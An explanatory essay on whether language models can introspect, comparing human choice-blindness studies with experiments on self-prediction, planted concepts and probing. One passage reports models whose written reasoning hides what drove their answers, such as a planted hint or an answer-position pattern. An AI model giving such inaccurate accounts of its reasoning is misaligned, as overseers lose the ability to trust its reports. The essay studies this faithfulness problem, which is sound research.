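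When people explain a choice they did not make, their explanation can't be right. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues created such cases in an experiment published in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26 per cent of these swaps. In the other cases, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only that face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) compared explanations of real and swapped choices and found them similar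 in most respects, including how certain and detailed they were.

The similarity suggests, but doesn't prove, that people may also make up some reasons for their real choices. Someone who misses the swap has failed to remember or to look closely, and may be describing the face in front of them. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped participants recall, step by step, how they had made each choice. These participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps. People's access to their own choices therefore seems to depend a good deal on how an interviewer questions them.

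### The size of a model and the size of its answers

A full account of a language model would take up far more room than the model has for text. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 16 trillion bits. If the model can attend to a million tokens at once, each one of 100,000 possible tokens, then a token carries at most 16.6 bits and the whole text at most 16.6 million. The weights hold almost a million times as much. Even with each weight rounded to four bits, the ratio would be about 240,000 to one. An answer of a thousand tokens could convey about a billionth of what is in the original weights.

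The model uses its weights in every calculation without needing to read them. But people also use their neurons in every thought, and they can't report what those neurons are doing. A model with access to the file of its own weights could read it in about a million parts. Like an outside engineer, it would then have every number but still have to do most of the work of understanding them.

The experiments on language models described below each test whether a model can report one small fact about itself, not whether it knows itself completely. The fact might be the next word it would write, or which of several hundred concepts someone has inserted into its activations. Naming one of 821 equally likely concepts takes fewer than ten bits of information.

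### Explanations learned from other people

A language model can be wrong about how it did even a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers traced the features active inside the model and found two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that it had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

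Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic. Nothing in this training forced its explanations to match its method. The shoppers may likewise have drawn their explanations from common knowledge about why people buy stockings.

Language models show a similar position effect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice example in a prompt was the first option. Models then tended to choose the first option for a new question, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer. In other experiments, models used hints about the answer that researchers had planted in the prompt, but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases.

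### What separates introspection from a good guess

A true self-report may come from general knowledge. A model that says it is a neural network learned this from its training text, and it would give the same answer whatever was happening inside it. Researchers therefore look for what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can usually notice without watching their own behaviour, while others must rely on outward signs.

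Researchers disagree about whether introspection requires such an advantage. The case in dispute involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses the next token. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that wrote a short text and then correctly inferred from it whether its temperature was high or low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the text and the text influenced the report.

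In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report that they have a fever, but so could anyone else in the room who read the thermometer.

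In tests, four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. When the models judged their own temperature, they were no more accurate than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence.

Privileged access also fails to explain some results involving a model's activations. In one type of experiment, researchers divide sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce, show the model some examples from each group, and ask it to sort new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that a simple classifier with access only to the words, not to the model's later activations, did at least as well. When they changed the grouping so that it no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy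 fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's knowledge of it. They asked models about the short answers the models would give in imaginary situations. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". These were ordinary questions, not ones designed to defeat any prediction. Before special training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer.

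The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35 per cent, so extra examples did not close the gap.

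In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without giving it any new questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. This suggests that it wasn't just recalling facts about itself from the earlier training. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out what it would write and then reads off the second letter. That would explain why the models failed to predict anything about longer answers, such as the name of a story's main character. It would also limit how useful self-prediction is, because anyone can find out what a model would write by running it.

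However, an advantage over another model may have a simpler explanation than introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that every model resembles itself most, so its answers should fit its own behaviour best even without introspection. They measured 21 open models' knowledge of grammar by comparing the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence, and by asking it directly which sentence was better. If models could introspect, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than the probabilities of a near-twin, a model with the same design whose training started from different random numbers. They found no such advantage, and a similar experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

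This is a strong objection to comparisons between very different models, such as Llama and GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain as easily why GPT-4o's predictions followed the change in its behaviour. The two experiments also differ because Song, Mahowald and Hu used models with no training in self-prediction, which a model may need before it can put whatever access it has into words.

### Noticing a planted concept

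In experiments first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed models' activations directly, so that the text would not contain the correct report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks about a word such as "dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
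2. Tell the model that researchers may plant a thought in its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the dust pattern to the activations while the model processes the question and answers it.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a planted thought and names it correctly, and reports noticing it before it has written the word.

The last condition prevents the model from learning about the planted concept by reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most favourable layer and strength. It and the other released models never reported a thought in 100 trials with nothing planted. The planted patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. Its failures were often odd. After researchers planted "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added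 that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, which resembles choice blindness, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the corresponding concept in the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had written it. People in choice blindness experiments accept a choice that isn't theirs because they miss the difference, whereas the model's answer depended on a record of its earlier state, which Lindsey had altered.

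Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the planted-thought experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen reported a planted thought in 54 per cent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". The wrong guesses were typically common, concrete words, with no sign of a link to the planted concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

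Their control questions also call for caution. When a concept was planted at one of the layers where detection worked well, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to notice planted thoughts more often than this, so a general tendency to agree may explain part of the effect but not all of it.

Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could distinguish planted thoughts from ordinary trials, but they often classified these new trials as planted thoughts too. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

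Singh and colleagues hold that a model introspects in the strong sense only if it represents its own internal states and has privileged access to them. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some limit. The program could be highly accurate without representing its own state as altered. They accept that accuracy alone could never show that a model meets this demanding standard. Researchers would also need to find the mechanism behind the report.

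*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) partly explains how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects planted concepts. One set of features makes the model answer no by default when asked whether it detects one. Planted concepts activate earlier features that suppress this set, which allows the model to answer yes. Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network. Different concepts activate different early features, so the mechanism is more complicated than a single detector, but it still fits the view that detecting a concept and identifying it are separate abilities.

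### How easy the question is

Later work suggests that models can often report more than they do when simply asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), planting a concept in a model raised the probability that it would say it detected one only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but a different prompt greatly improved its detection. Weakening the features that make Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Developers train many models to deny having thoughts, and this training may also suppress accurate reports.

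However, a model may succeed at such a task because the task is easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one. Chance accuracy is 11.1 per cent. They also trained a probe to find the answer in the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time.

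Even untrained networks with random weights contained some information about the disturbance. With a strong disturbance, a probe found the right sentence about 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent when there was no disturbance. The model can therefore succeed without a general ability to inspect itself, because the answer is easy to extract. Its success also depends on the details of the test, and the fully trained model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues disturbed a slightly later layer.

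Evidence about whether models know more about themselves than outsiders do is mixed. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to describe their own internal workings more accurately than other models could, even when the others were more capable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds no advantage when it applies Binder and colleagues' comparison to predictions of how an answer would change if the prompt changed. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself.

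Differences in model size and in the kind of question asked may explain some of the disagreement. An outsider can learn from examples how a model responds to changes in a prompt, but describing the model's activations may be easier for a model that already represents information in the same way. If so, a nearly identical model should do almost as well as the model itself, and comparisons with unrelated models can't rule out this explanation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats privileged access as a hypothesis with results on both sides.

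Training may eventually matter more than the access models have by default. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned to report simple internal signals. A model can learn to report correctly by using something that accompanies the signal instead of the signal itself, much as the temperature reports were based on how crazy a sentence was. Changing the signal directly during training makes this shortcut less reliable, and the models came to depend on it less. Researchers can check such reports because they can measure the signal themselves.
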